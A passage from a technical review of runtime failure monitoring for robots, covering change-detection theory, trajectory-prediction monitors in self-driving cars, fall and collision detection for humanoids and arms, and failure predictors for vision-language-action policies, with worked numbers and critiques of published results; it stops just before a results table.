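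Lao and Sundaramoorthi (2019), in *Minimum Delay Object Detection from Video*, add up a neural network's detections over video frames to report a new object with as little delay as possible. They explicitly assume that, once the object's class and path are known, the remaining errors are independent from frame to frame. But they also list partial occlusion and lighting among the causes of errors, and a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car may stay half hidden for many frames, so the errors in those frames may not be independent.

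The theory doesn't strictly need independent samples. *Change, dependence, and discovery* describes how Lai extended it in 1998 to dependent data by comparing how probable each new sample is given all the previous ones. To use this on robots, engineers would need good models of how each score depends on earlier ones, both in normal operation and during failures, and they rarely have enough failures to fit the second model.

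Many robot failures also develop gradually. If trouble raises the mean score steadily from 0 to 1 over one second, the scores in the first half-second still lower W on average. With the threshold at 12.1, the alarm comes about 1.2 seconds after the trouble begins, compared with 0.48 seconds for a sudden shift. The theory also assumes that the abnormal data continue until the alarm, but a mug that slips out of the gripper in 0.2 seconds produces only ten samples.

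### Tests on self-driving cars

Researchers have tested these methods on cars that predict where nearby vehicles will go. The car compares each prediction with what the vehicle then did, and a change in the errors suggests that the car has entered a kind of scene its predictor cannot handle. For the tests, the researchers slightly altered recorded vehicle tracks from a chosen moment onward to make the predictions much worse. They therefore knew exactly when the problem began, and every test had the abrupt change that the theory assumes.

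Guo and colleagues set the thresholds so that all detectors had the same mean time to false alarm. On one city-driving dataset, a CUSUM given both error distributions had a worst-case average delay of 3 samples. Replacing the troubled distribution with a simple bell curve raised the delay to 5 samples, and replacing both distributions raised it to 8. A test that compares each error with a recent average had a delay of 15 samples, and a chi-square test had a delay of 50. After the onset, the three versions of CUSUM added an average of 1.98, 0.95 and 0.54 to W per sample, so the delay grew as the evidence per sample shrank, much as Lorden's formula predicts.

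The car's real delay would be longer than the reported delays, which count samples from the onset and leave out the wait to compute each error. In this dataset each error covers six future frames, so the car has to wait six frames before it can compute the error.

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that prediction errors in normal driving switch between a low and a high level, for example when a car leaves a busy city centre for a highway. A single threshold tends to be too sensitive when errors are at the high level and too slow when they are at the low level. Their version of CUSUM estimates the current level and uses a separate running total and threshold for each.

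In simulated sequences where each level tended to persist, this cut the delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2 and lengthened the mean time to false alarm from about 1,200 steps to 2,200. When the level never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 steps to 11.8. Improvement in both measures is consistent with Lorden's bound because a better description of normal driving makes each sample taken during trouble more informative. For any given description, raising the alarm earlier still means more false alarms.

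Detection again took longer with less knowledge of the troubled distribution. At a false-alarm rate of about 0.035, the delay was 8.2 steps with full knowledge, 9.1 with partial knowledge and 12.4 with none. Guo and Su define this rate as one divided by the mean time to false alarm, which would mean a false alarm about every 29 steps. That is hard to reconcile with the thousands of steps in their other test, so the rate may have a different unit.

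A later paper, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), deals with dependent samples directly. It models how the error switches between levels as a hidden Markov chain, in which the chance of each level depends on the previous one. The detector compares pairs of successive errors with pairs from normal driving, so it can detect a change in how errors follow one another even if their overall spread stays the same. It doesn't need a description of the problem in advance.

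Across three driving datasets, this method's delays were 15 to 35% shorter than those of the best competing detector at a similar mean time to false alarm. Occasional very large errors also slowed it less than the classical CUSUM. Compared with bell-curve errors, two distributions with more extreme values lengthened its delay by 17 and 18%, and CUSUM's by 38 and 52%. These comparisons used a "mean time to false alarm" of about 2, with no unit given. The unit can't be time steps, because a detector that raised an alarm every other step could not have an average delay of 17. The delays are useful for ranking the methods, but without the unit an operator couldn't tell how often the car would raise a false alarm.

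### Even a perfect forecaster raises false alarms

Suppose a monitor has no noise and, at every step, outputs the exact probability p that the rollout will fail, given everything observed so far. When it outputs 20%, the rollout goes on to fail one time in five.

Such a forecast is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value. If the evidence so far implied that the forecast would rise on average, the forecast should already be higher. It can still move a lot in a single rollout, rising when the mug starts to tilt and falling when the gripper steadies it. It ends at 1 for a failure or 0 for a success.

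Suppose the robot fails in 1% of rollouts and the alarm sounds when p reaches 20%. In 10,000 rollouts, 100 fail. If the forecast moves in small steps, every failed rollout passes through 20% on its way to 100%, so all 100 trigger an alarm. But only one in five rollouts that reach 20% goes on to fail, so the alarm sounds in 500 rollouts, or 5% of the total. Of those 500 alarms, 400 are false.

The general rule comes from the optional stopping theorem, a martingale result that Veeravalli and Banerjee review. If monitoring stops at the first alarm or at the end of the rollout, whichever comes first, the average forecast at that moment equals the starting forecast. The forecast ends at 0 in rollouts without an alarm, so the chance of an alarm times the alarm level equals the failure rate, here 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. Other alarm levels give the following counts.

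| Alarm when p reaches | Alarms in 10,000 rollouts | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 111 | 100 | 11 |

A failure forecast that rises in small steps passes 5% before 20% and 20% before 90%, so a lower alarm threshold gives earlier warning in every failed rollout. It also causes more false alarms. These aren't forecasting errors, because a false alarm at the 20% threshold comes from a rollout that really had a one-in-five chance of failing when the alarm went off and happened to succeed.

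If the mug slips without any earlier sign, p may jump from 1% to nearly 100% in one step. The jump triggers a true alarm and adds no false ones, but it leaves little or no lead time. A monitor with very few false alarms may therefore recognise most failures only as they happen. Whether the forecast moves smoothly or in jumps, at most 5% of rollouts can have an alarm at the 20% level, by Kolmogorov's inequality, which is also in Veeravalli and Banerjee's review.

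Better sensors can help, because even a perfect monitor is limited by the data it receives. A touch sensor in the gripper might detect a weak grip that doesn't show on camera, so the monitor could tell failures from successes sooner. But some uncertainty remains with any sensors, because many policies choose their actions partly at random, and no measurement can reveal an action before the policy has chosen it.

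This argument holds even without independent samples or a sharp onset, so it covers cases that Lorden's formula doesn't. But it requires an accurate forecast, which is hard to obtain.

### Training a forecast to be consistent over time

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, train networks to forecast whether a VLA will succeed. They judge the forecasts by a sequential Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast at a given time and the final outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the rollout succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. They prove that the best possible forecast is the expected outcome given the history so far, which reinforcement learning calls the value function. When the outcome is only success or failure, this value is the probability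 of success, so it matches the perfect forecaster of the previous argument, except that it predicts success instead of failure.

The usual way to train such a network is to compare its forecast at every step with the final outcome. If a mug nearly slips and the robot then recovers, the moment of the near-slip gets the label "success". Temporal-difference training instead compares each forecast with the next one, and only the last forecast with the outcome. The loss for a rollout of T steps is

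Σ (fₜ − fₜ₊₁)² + (f_T − y)²

where fₜ is the forecast at step t, y is the outcome and the sum runs over all steps before the last. During each update, the training procedure holds the later forecast fixed. The value of fₜ that minimises the loss is then the average of the forecasts that follow similar moments, which is exactly the martingale property. The near-slip gets a label that reflects how other rollouts went from similar positions.

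The effect of temporal-difference training depends on the network and its inputs. In recurrent networks that receive only the VLA's action or token probabilities, it raised ROC-AUC on unseen tasks in all five combinations of VLA and test set, with the largest gain from 0.544 to 0.702. In recurrent networks that receive the VLA's internal activity, it did so in three of six combinations. In a simpler network without memory, it lowered ROC-AUC in all six but improved the Brier score in five, so better-calibrated forecasts do not always rank failures above successes more reliably.

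Forecasts improved as the rollouts went on, which is expected when evidence arrives gradually. Temporal-difference training did about as well as the usual method early in a rollout and better later, when less time remained to act on a warning.

When failures are rare, it may be hard to forecast better than by always predicting the overall success rate. The VLA UniVLA, for example, succeeded in 90.6% of its simulated attempts. Always predicting 90.6% would give a Brier score of about 0.085, while the best trained network had a worse score of 0.100 on unseen tasks.

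Moving to another robot reduced performance more. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied a forecaster trained in simulation directly to a real WidowX arm, where its ROC-AUC was 0.537. Its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting a 50% chance of success.

A forecast can also become wrong when only the failure rate changes. The dataset for a real Franka arm contained 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. Suppose a forecaster trained on such data is perfectly calibrated and gives a 20% chance of failure, or odds of 1 to 4. If the same robot fails only once in 100 attempts in daily use, and its failures and successes otherwise look the same, the correct odds are 99 times lower, at 1 to 396. The chance of failure is then about 0.25%, so an operator who stopped the robot at "20%" would almost always be stopping an attempt that would have succeeded.

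## How much warning can a robot get before a fall or a collision?

A robot has only a fraction of a second to detect and respond to a fall or a collision with a person. If a humanoid topples like a weight on top of a stiff leg 0.7 m long, it reaches the ground in about 0.8 seconds when it starts from rest at a lean of 10 degrees, and in about 0.6 seconds from 20 degrees. A shove makes the fall faster. An arm's joints register a collision only after contact has begun, so delays there are best measured in milliseconds.

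### When a stumble becomes a fall

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a fall monitor for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Its fallback is a second network that takes over from the walking controller and turns the body so that the arms and torso hit the ground instead of the head and hands. In simulation, this reduced the peak contact force by 68% compared with leaving the walking controller on.

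To train the monitor, Meng and colleagues simulated 81,920 walks and added up to three kinds of disturbance to each, such as a shove, a slipping foot, noisy sensors or delayed commands. Each simulated robot tried to recover and eventually fell. Labelling the data was hard because a stumble turns into an unavoidable fall gradually. If the robot hits the ground at time T, they label every state up to 2T/3 as safe and every state in the last 100 milliseconds as falling. They call the states in between ambiguous and leave them out of the training loss, so the monitor is not penalized for either answer there. For a robot that hits the ground after 3 seconds, the safe states end at 2.0 seconds and the falling states begin at 2.9.

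The monitor is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small recurrent network that carries a summary of earlier readings to the next step. It takes in the tilt and rotation of the pelvis and the angle and speed of every joint, and 50 times a second it classifies the robot's state as safe or falling. Each classification takes less than half a millisecond, so computation uses almost none of the warning time.

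Meng and colleagues also tried other boundaries for the falling states. The last column below converts their per-state false-alarm rates into false readings per hour, at 180,000 readings an hour.

| States labelled as falling | Ambiguous states | False-alarm rate per state | Lead time | False readings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | left out | 0.04% | 0.29 s | 72 |
| Last 0.2 s | left out | 0.06% | 0.41 s | 108 |
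| Last 0.4 s | left out | 0.16% | 0.70 s | 288 |
| Last third of the walk | none | 4.1% | 1.22 s | 7,380 |

In the first three rows, the false-alarm rate rises by a factor of about 1.4 with each extra tenth of a second of warning. This resembles the exponential increase in the theory of detection delay, though three points are too few to show that the relationship is exponential.

The 4.1% false-alarm rate in the last row probably overstates how much a longer warning increases false alarms, because Meng and colleagues trained that version without leaving out any ambiguous states. Leaving them out made a large difference elsewhere. When the last 0.2 seconds were labelled as falling and everything earlier as safe, the network had a false-alarm rate of 0.35% and a lead time of only 0.18 seconds, both worse than in the second row. If the pattern of the first three rows continued, a lead time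 of 1.22 seconds would come with a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%.

False alarms may also account for some of the 1.22 seconds of warning. At a false-positive rate of 4.1%, the monitor gives about two false readings a second, and an early one in a walk that later ended in a fall would count as a long warning.

It is also unclear which version gave 0.41 seconds. The table lists it for the network trained with the last 0.2 seconds labelled as falling, but the text gives it for the one trained with the last 0.1 seconds. The paper's conclusion reports a false-alarm rate of 0.06%, which fits the table.

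### False readings and false alarms

The 0.06% setting gives 108 false readings an hour, and the number of separate false alarms depends on how those readings cluster. If each came alone, the robot would have a false alarm about every 33 seconds. If they came in bursts of ten, each lasting a fifth of a second, there would be about 11 false alarms an hour. Either rate would be too high for this fallback, because a false alarm switches a robot that is still on its feet to a controller trained to fall well. Ordinary walking should produce fewer false readings than these tests, in which something was always disturbing the robot, but Meng and colleagues don't report a rate for undisturbed walking.

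In the paper's tests on the real robot, people pushed it as it walked. Gentle pushes caused no false alarms, and strong ones reliably triggered the protective fall. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't give the number of pushes. If there were 20 gentle ones, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% per push (the upper 95% limit). A short series of pushes also can't rule out a few false alarms an hour.

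When Meng and colleagues switched to a walking controller with a different gait, they had to retrain the monitor because the robot's normal movements had changed. The fallback, a protective controller, worked without retraining and halved the peak contact force compared with letting the joints go limp but damped. Retraining the monitor takes only about five minutes on one graphics card, but someone has to simulate a new set of falls first. The whole system is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, which excludes stairs and ledges, where falls often do the most damage.

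### Longer warnings for a standing robot

Researchers at the University of Michigan have reported much longer lead times for robots that are standing still. In *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot*, Mungai and Grizzle (2023) began with a simulated four-link robot that could fall only forwards or backwards. They wanted at least 0.2 seconds of warning, the time existing reflex controllers needed.

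Mungai and Grizzle faced the same labelling problem as Meng and colleagues. Labelling every moment of a failed attempt as falling would give the longest warning, but a push just strong enough to topple the robot looks almost the same at first as one just too weak. They therefore tried different lengths for the part labelled as falling and kept the longest that caused no false alarms or misses on the training and validation data. Their better classifier then gave an average lead time of 0.48 seconds for sudden pushes and 0.97 seconds for gradual ones. Training it on both kinds of push reduced the average by only 0.08 seconds. The same change reduced the lead time of a simpler classifier, which compares each new reading with the ones just before it, by 0.19 seconds.

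*Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (Mungai, Prabhakaran and Grizzle, 2023) describes a monitor for Digit, a two-legged robot that is 1.6 m tall and weighs 48 kg. The monitor applies a small convolutional network to the last ten readings, taken at 40 per second. In one version, raising the alarm threshold from a probability of 0.5 to 0.9 cut the false-alarm rate from 27% to zero and shortened the lead time only from 1.79 to 1.66 seconds. These false-alarm rates are per trajectory, whereas those for the G1 are per state. In simulation, the final version had an average lead time of 1.52 seconds and no false alarms.

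Digit's lead times are long partly because a standing robot can rock for a while before it falls. The standing controller could absorb a sudden push of up to about 207 newtons. In one simulated example, the alarm sounded 2.40 seconds after a push of 224 newtons, and the robot fell 5.35 seconds after the push. A robot that trips while running has no such interval. The researchers also count a fall as complete only when the robot's centre of mass has dropped below a tenth of its starting height, about 12 cm from the ground, so part of the lead time comes when no controller could still save the robot.

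The researchers pushed the real Digit with a pole while it was attached to a slack cable. The monitor detected all 28 falls and raised no false alarms in the 53 trajectories where the robot stayed up, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be up to about 5.5%. The average time from push to alarm was 0.99 seconds, compared with 0.44 seconds in simulation. Mungai and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker pushes, since weak pushes in simulation also took longer to detect. They couldn't measure lead time on the real robot because they cut the motor power and let the cable catch it before it reached the ground.

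*Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) then ran the monitor live. Each prediction took about 6 of the 25 milliseconds available between readings. In simulation, the alarm switched Digit to its manufacturer's controller, which prevented 97% of the falls. An alarm from this monitor therefore means that the robot will fall if it stays on its current controller, whereas the G1 should respond to an alarm by no longer trying to recover and bracing for the fall.

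The live tests on the real robot were less informative because the recovery controller took over after every alarm. The monitor raised an alarm in seven of just over a dozen runs and predicted an average of 1.04 seconds until the fall. Nobody could tell which of those seven runs would have ended in a fall without the recovery, so the false-alarm rate and the true lead time are unknown. Any monitor that triggers a successful recovery has this problem.

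The monitor, which had been trained only on pushes to the middle of the back, did worse on pushes from new directions. When Prabhakaran and colleagues simulated pushes at 16 points around the body, the false-alarm rate rose from zero to 8% on average and to 13% for pushes from the side. Its estimates of the time left before a fall also became much worse. For falls less than a second away, the average error rose from 0.01 seconds to about 0.25 seconds, which is longer than the 0.2 seconds the fallback needs.

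Further training on side pushes removed nearly all of these false alarms but shortened the warnings:

| Simulated pushes | False-alarm rate, before → after | Lead time, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the back, as in the original training | 0 → 0 | 1.52 → 1.18 s |
| 16 points, straight on | 8% → 0 | 1.35 → 1.18 s |
| 16 points, at an angle | 8% → 0.3% | 1.43 → 1.26 s |

The paper's text gives lead times of 2.54 and 2.41 seconds for the pushes at 16 points, but this report uses the figures in the paper's table, which fit the rest of its results better. The first row shows the drawback of generality most clearly. The original monitor already had no false alarms on pushes to the back, so the extra training brought no improvement there and shortened the warning by 0.34 seconds. Digit could tolerate that loss because it still had more than a second of warning, but the G1, which averaged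 0.41 seconds, could not.

### Detecting a collision from the joints

A robot arm without touch-sensitive skin can detect a collision from its motors and joint sensors. In *Robot Collisions*, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) compare several ways of doing this and favour the momentum observer, which they had helped to develop.

For a single joint, the momentum is the arm's inertia about that joint multiplied by its angular speed. A model of the arm predicts how the momentum should change, given the motor's torque, gravity and friction. The observer compares this prediction with the measured momentum and attributes the difference to a torque from outside. Its estimate r follows the true outside torque τ according to

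dr/dt = K(τ − r)

where K is the observer's gain, in units of "per second". If a collision suddenly applies a constant torque τ, the solution is

r(t) = τ(1 − e⁻ᴷᵗ)

The alarm sounds when r reaches a threshold ε. Setting r(t) = ε and solving for t gives the delay:

t = (1/K) ln[τ/(τ − ε)]

With a gain of 50 per second and a threshold of 5 newton-metres (Nm), a torque of 20 Nm triggers the alarm after 6 milliseconds. A torque of 6 Nm takes 36 milliseconds, because r has to rise close to its final value. A torque below 5 Nm never triggers the alarm. Raising the gain to 500 shortens the two delays to 0.6 and 3.6 milliseconds.

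The drawback of a high gain is that it amplifies noise. The observer calculates r by multiplying a momentum error by K, and rapid jitter in the measured speed adds to that error. If the inertia is 0.5 kg m² and the measured speed jitters by 0.02 radians per second, the momentum error is 0.01 kg m²/s. This adds 0.5 Nm to r at a gain of 50 and 5 Nm at a gain of 500, where jitter alone could reach the 5 Nm threshold. A lower gain averages the jitter over a longer time, so it also responds more slowly.

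Engineers can raise the threshold to keep out the extra noise, but this loses some or all of the gain in speed. Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors*, measured the effect on a parallel robot, in which three jointed legs move one platform. For each observer gain, they set the threshold at twice the largest force the observer estimated during contact-free motion. They then drove the robot into a fixed traffic pylon and recorded the delay in milliseconds.

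| Detector | Threshold | Platform hit | First link hit | Second link hit | Object clamped in a leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer, gain 20 | 13 N | 12 | 14 | 34 | 41 |
| Observer, gain 100 | 22 N | 6 | 10 | 24 | 41 |
| Observer, gain 135 | 29 N | 6 | 10 | 25 | 47 |
| Observer, gain 200 | 43 N | 6 | 11 | no alarm | no alarm |
| Observer, gain 500 | 108 N | 6 | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
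| With motion sensor | 29 N | 3 | 6 | 17 | 39 |

Between gains of 100 and 500, the threshold rose almost in proportion to the gain. Raising the gain above 100 did not speed up the detection of any contact, and the highest gain missed three of the four contacts. The number of misses may be slightly overstated, because the robot stopped as soon as the lowest-gain observer raised its alarm. If it had kept pushing, the force might have reached some of the higher thresholds.

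For the method in the last row, Mohammad and colleagues added a cheap motion sensor to the platform to measure acceleration and rotation, then calculated the outside force directly. At the same threshold as the observer with a gain of 135, this cut the delay by 17 to 50%. Better information shortened the delay without a lower threshold, as the theory of detection delay would suggest. One sensor is enough on this robot because the platform's motion determines the motion of the legs. An ordinary arm with its joints in a chain would normally need several sensors.

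### After the first few milliseconds

Haddadin and colleagues simulated an arm hitting a person's head at 2 m/s and concluded that nearly immediate detection would need a gain of at least 500 per second. On their real arms, noise, model errors and communication delays limited the gain to between 25 and 75.

In another test, a real arm struck the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 m/s. The contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the alarm came about 5 milliseconds after the force began to rise. Gain caused only part of the delay. The arm's joints are slightly springy, so the force also took time to reach the sensors behind them. When a person blocked a moving arm by hand in a separate test, the arm took about 200 milliseconds to stop after the alarm.

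The initial impact is therefore over long before the arm can stop, and only limits on the arm's speed and moving mass can soften it. The alarm can still reduce how hard and how long the arm keeps pushing, which matters most when a person is trapped against something. *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) reports an earlier experiment on the parallel robot, with a collision at up to 0.9 m/s. The estimated force passed a 12-newton threshold within 10 milliseconds, but the measured force still peaked at 80 newtons as the robot stopped. Cameras could give a warning before contact, but Haddadin and colleagues note that avoidance cannot be guaranteed because people move too fast.

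### An unexpected load

The threshold of a momentum observer has to allow for errors in the arm's model as well as noise. Haddadin and colleagues recommend recording the observer's output during a long series of movements without contact and setting the threshold slightly above the largest value. This works as long as later movements and loads are like the recorded ones.

Suppose the arm picks up a 2 kg object that is missing from its model and holds it 0.5 m out from the shoulder joint. Gravity then adds a torque of

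2 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.5 m = 9.8 Nm

The observer treats the torque from the object's weight as an outside torque, and r settles at 9.8 Nm. With a threshold of 5 Nm and a gain of 50, a false alarm sounds about 14 milliseconds after the arm takes the full weight and stays on while the arm holds the object there. If the arm draws the object in to 0.1 m from the shoulder, the extra torque falls to 2 Nm and the alarm stops.

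Raising the threshold to 15 Nm would stop the alarm but make the monitor less sensitive to upward pushes than to downward ones. A contact that pushes the arm down would need to add only 5.2 Nm to trigger it. If the arm came down on someone's hand, the hand would push up and would need to apply 24.8 Nm, because it would first have to cancel the load. At 0.5 m from the shoulder, 24.8 Nm takes a force of about 50 newtons, compared with 10 newtons for the original threshold and an empty gripper.

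Haddadin and colleagues suggest filtering slow changes out of r, so that a steady load fades from the signal while a sharp collision still shows up. But the filter also hides slow contacts. If an arm presses a person against a wall and the torque rises by 50 Nm every second, the filtered signal at a gain of 50 never exceeds 1 Nm, however hard the arm ends up pressing. Haddadin and colleagues point out that the unfiltered estimate can run in parallel to catch such forces, but it still needs a threshold that allows for the load.

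Another approach is to estimate the load's effect and subtract it. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) describes a walking robot with an arm. The researchers divide the outside force on the robot into a collision force and all other disturbances, which they try to isolate so that they can estimate the collision force accurately. The two may be hard to tell apart when a person leans gently on the arm, since that can produce the same slowly changing force as a load.

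The robot can also measure the load before it starts work. Shan and Pham (2024), in *Fast Payload Calibration for Sensorless Contact Estimation Using Model Pre-training*, trained neural networks in advance on 69 combinations of mass and centre of mass, using an industrial arm without force sensors. When the arm picks up an unknown object, it makes a four-second calibration movement and uses the motor currents from that movement to correct the model. This avoids a higher threshold, but an arm that picked up a new object every 20 seconds would spend a fifth of its time calibrating.

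## Why does a monitor tuned in one setting misfire in another?

When a robot arm raises a false alarm because its model leaves out the object it is holding, engineers can calculate the error and correct it. Monitors that learn from recorded rollouts also misfire in new settings, but the source of the error is harder to find. It may be the training rollouts or the signals the monitor reads.

### Harmless novelty

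Some monitors learn only from examples of the robot doing well, so nobody has to collect failures. One of the two scores that Seligmann and colleagues combine, for example, measures how unlikely a policy's internal features are, given those from its training data. But this score measures novelty, so a mug in a new colour can raise it as much as a slipping grip.

These false alarms matter a lot for VLAs, whose main attraction is that they can attempt new tasks. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rate of most leading VLAs at 30 to 60% on real robots with unseen instructions. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar task would also flag those successes, so 30 to 60% of its alarms would be false.

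Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, altered the camera images of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, but left the simulated scene unchanged. A black rectangle over part of the image cut the number of successes from 57 to 17 in 100 attempts. When the colour balance was changed instead, OpenVLA had no failures in 100 attempts, so a monitor that responded to the colours would have raised only false alarms. This result is surprising because the policy failed 43 times with unaltered images, and a recording error may explain it.

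Römer and colleagues try to avoid such false alarms by requiring uncertain actions as well as an unfamiliar scene.

### Failures of an unfamiliar kind

A monitor that learns from failures as well as successes can learn that the colour of the mug doesn't matter, but failures can be expensive or dangerous to collect. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) instead label the moments just before a human supervisor takes over as failures, so the robot doesn't have to damage anything to provide examples. Their monitor can still learn only from the kinds of trouble that came up under supervision.

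The mix of failures can differ greatly between settings. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures of a VLA called GR00T by kind. On a large set of simulated tasks, the robot handled the wrong object in 37% of failures and failed to grasp the right one in 9%. On a real arm with other tasks, the shares were 1% and 57%. A monitor trained on the simulated rollouts would have had few examples of failed grasps, the most common failure on the real arm. The mix also varies between policies. Gu and colleagues found that one VLA mostly failed by moving the arm erratically into odd poses, while OpenVLA mostly froze or shook.

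The labels can make this worse. Many monitors learn from rollouts in which every step of a failed attempt is labeled "failure", including the many steps after the mug has hit the floor. Podolinsky and colleagues suspected that such monitors learn to recognize the aftermath of known failures and so miss the signs that come before a new one. To test this, they trained the same network with and without the steps after the failure.

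To compare the results, they counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came by the time the mistake became apparent. They plotted this early detection rate against the false-alarm rate per rollout, from 0 to 40%, and reported the average height of the curve as a percentage. A perfect monitor scores 100. Random alarms would score at most about 20, because the share of failures they caught early would be no higher than their false-alarm rate.

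The researchers then tested the network on a skill missing from its training data, such as stacking objects or pushing a button. The network scored 21.6 when trained on whole failed rollouts, hardly better than random alarms, and 39.0 when trained only on the part before the failure. On unseen tasks in a smaller benchmark, this choice of training data made no clear difference. Even the better version did much worse on new skills than on new attempts at its training tasks, where it scored 67.8.

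### Learning the scene along with the behaviour

A VLA's internal activity reflects the counter, the lighting and the instruction as well as the planned movement. If most failures in the training data happened at one stove, a monitor that reads this activity can fit the data well by linking that stove to failure. *ActProbe* attributes such monitors' worse performance on unseen tasks to this mixing of scene and behaviour.

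Policies learn similar shortcuts. In a *LangForce* (2026) experiment, a policy that received images but no instructions fitted its training data almost as well as one that received both, with a loss of 0.13 compared with 0.08. The image-only policy could often infer the right action from the background or the lighting, but it almost always failed in a simulator that looked different. This is only indirect evidence about monitors, but a monitor that uses such a policy's features may pick up the same cues.

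Mahato and Ren provide more direct evidence. They used rollouts with the black rectangle to train a simple classifier that picks out the steps shortly before a failure from OpenVLA's internal activity. Its ROC-AUC was 0.972 on other rollouts with the rectangle but 0.689 on rollouts with image jitter. All the rollouts used the same five tasks and starting positions, so both figures might be lower in new scenes.

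Even the classifier with an ROC-AUC of 0.972 raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per rollout with unaltered images. Mahato and Ren had set the threshold so that 95% of individual steps in those same rollouts scored below it. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since the policy also fails with unaltered images.

### SAFE: reading the policy's internal features

Gu and colleagues trained their monitor, SAFE, on successes and failures from many tasks at once, hoping that failures look similar inside the policy whatever the task. When they plotted a VLA's internal features in two dimensions, the features from failing rollouts of different simulated tasks fell in one region, which they call the "failure zone". In one rollout, the features moved into this region when the robot dropped a pot.

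At each replanning step, SAFE takes the features from the VLA's last layer, just before the policy converts them into actions, and condenses them into one vector e. The simpler version, SAFE-MLP, passes each vector through a small network g and adds up the results:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

The function σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1, so after 20 steps the failure score s lies between 0 and 20. For a failed rollout, the training loss is the sum of (t − sₜ) over all steps, which pushes the score towards its maximum. For a successful one, the loss is the sum of sₜ, which pushes the score towards zero. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Both versions need only one label per rollout, success or failure, and add less than a millisecond to each step.

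To stop rollout length from giving failures away, Gu and colleagues compared all rollouts of a task in one of the simulators at the length of the shortest one. They report these ROC-AUC values:

| Policy and setting | SAFE-LSTM, seen → unseen tasks | SAFE-MLP, seen → unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated tabletop (LIBERO) | 0.702 → 0.725 | 0.727 → 0.735 |
| π0-FAST, simulated tabletop (LIBERO) | 0.930 → 0.845 | 0.901 → 0.804 |
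| π0, simulated tabletop (LIBERO) | 0.770 → 0.711 | 0.735 → 0.733 |
| π0 reproduction, simulated copies of real scenes (SimplerEnv) | 0.889 → 0.801 | 0.895 → 0.848 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.773 → 0.587 | 0.868 → 0.642 |

SAFE-MLP averaged 0.780 on unseen tasks across the simulated settings, and the best competing method averaged 0.739. The drop on unseen tasks was much larger on the real arm, where Gu and colleagues held out three of 13 tasks at a time. The plotted features of the real arm's successes and failures also overlapped, with no clear failure zone. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so the failures had less in common.

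In one simulated test, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. Some starting layouts may be harder than others, which would make these good forecasts. But the network could also have learned which tasks often fail, which would not help on a new task.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a real arm with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. With the policy π0, SAFE had an F1 of 0.41, while a rule that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, the scores were 0.75 and 0.77. The comparison is slightly unfair to SAFE because its F1 is an average over nine thresholds, some strict enough to suppress most alarms.

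Rajaprakash and colleagues then ran the policies in altered scenes and with reworded instructions, and used these rollouts to train the monitor and set its threshold. F1 rose to 0.54 with π0, still well below the always-alarm rule, and to 0.81 with π0-FAST. In simulation, altering both the images and the instructions worked better than altering either alone. The more varied training may have delayed the warnings, as it did for the humanoid Digit when its fall monitor's training included pushes from the side, but the tests didn't measure the time to alarm.

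### ActProbe: reading only the actions

The monitor in *ActProbe* computes two numbers from the action chunks and does not use the camera images or the policy's internal activity. The policy outputs a chunk of H actions at a time, and the robot carries out s of them before replanning. Each action is a list of D numbers, such as the movement of the gripper in each direction. The action that the policy, planning at time t, intends for time k is written a(k | t).

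The temporal consistency error, TCE, measures how far the new plan departs from what remained of the old one:

TCEₜ = 1/((H − s)D) × Σ ‖a(t+i | t−s) − a(t+i | t)‖²

The sum runs over the H − s time steps that both plans cover, from i = 0 to H − s − 1. The action chunk magnitude, ACM, measures the size of the new plan:

ACMₜ = √( Σ ‖a(t+i | t)‖² )

The ACM sum runs over all H actions in a chunk, from i = 0 to H − 1. For example, a gripper might move along a line, with a policy that plans four actions at a time and a robot that carries out the first two before the policy plans again. If the last two movements in the old plan were 1.0 and 1.2, and the new plan is 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, the plans differ by 0 and 0.4 where they overlap. TCE is then (0 + 0.16)/2 = 0.08, and ACM is √(1 + 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.16) = 1.47. A high TCE means the policy keeps changing its plan, and a high ACM often means a large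 correction.

A small recurrent network turns these numbers into a probability of failure. Besides the actions, it uses the elapsed time and a numerical summary of the written instruction.

*ActProbe* reports these ROC-AUC values, based on the highest score in the first quarter of each rollout:

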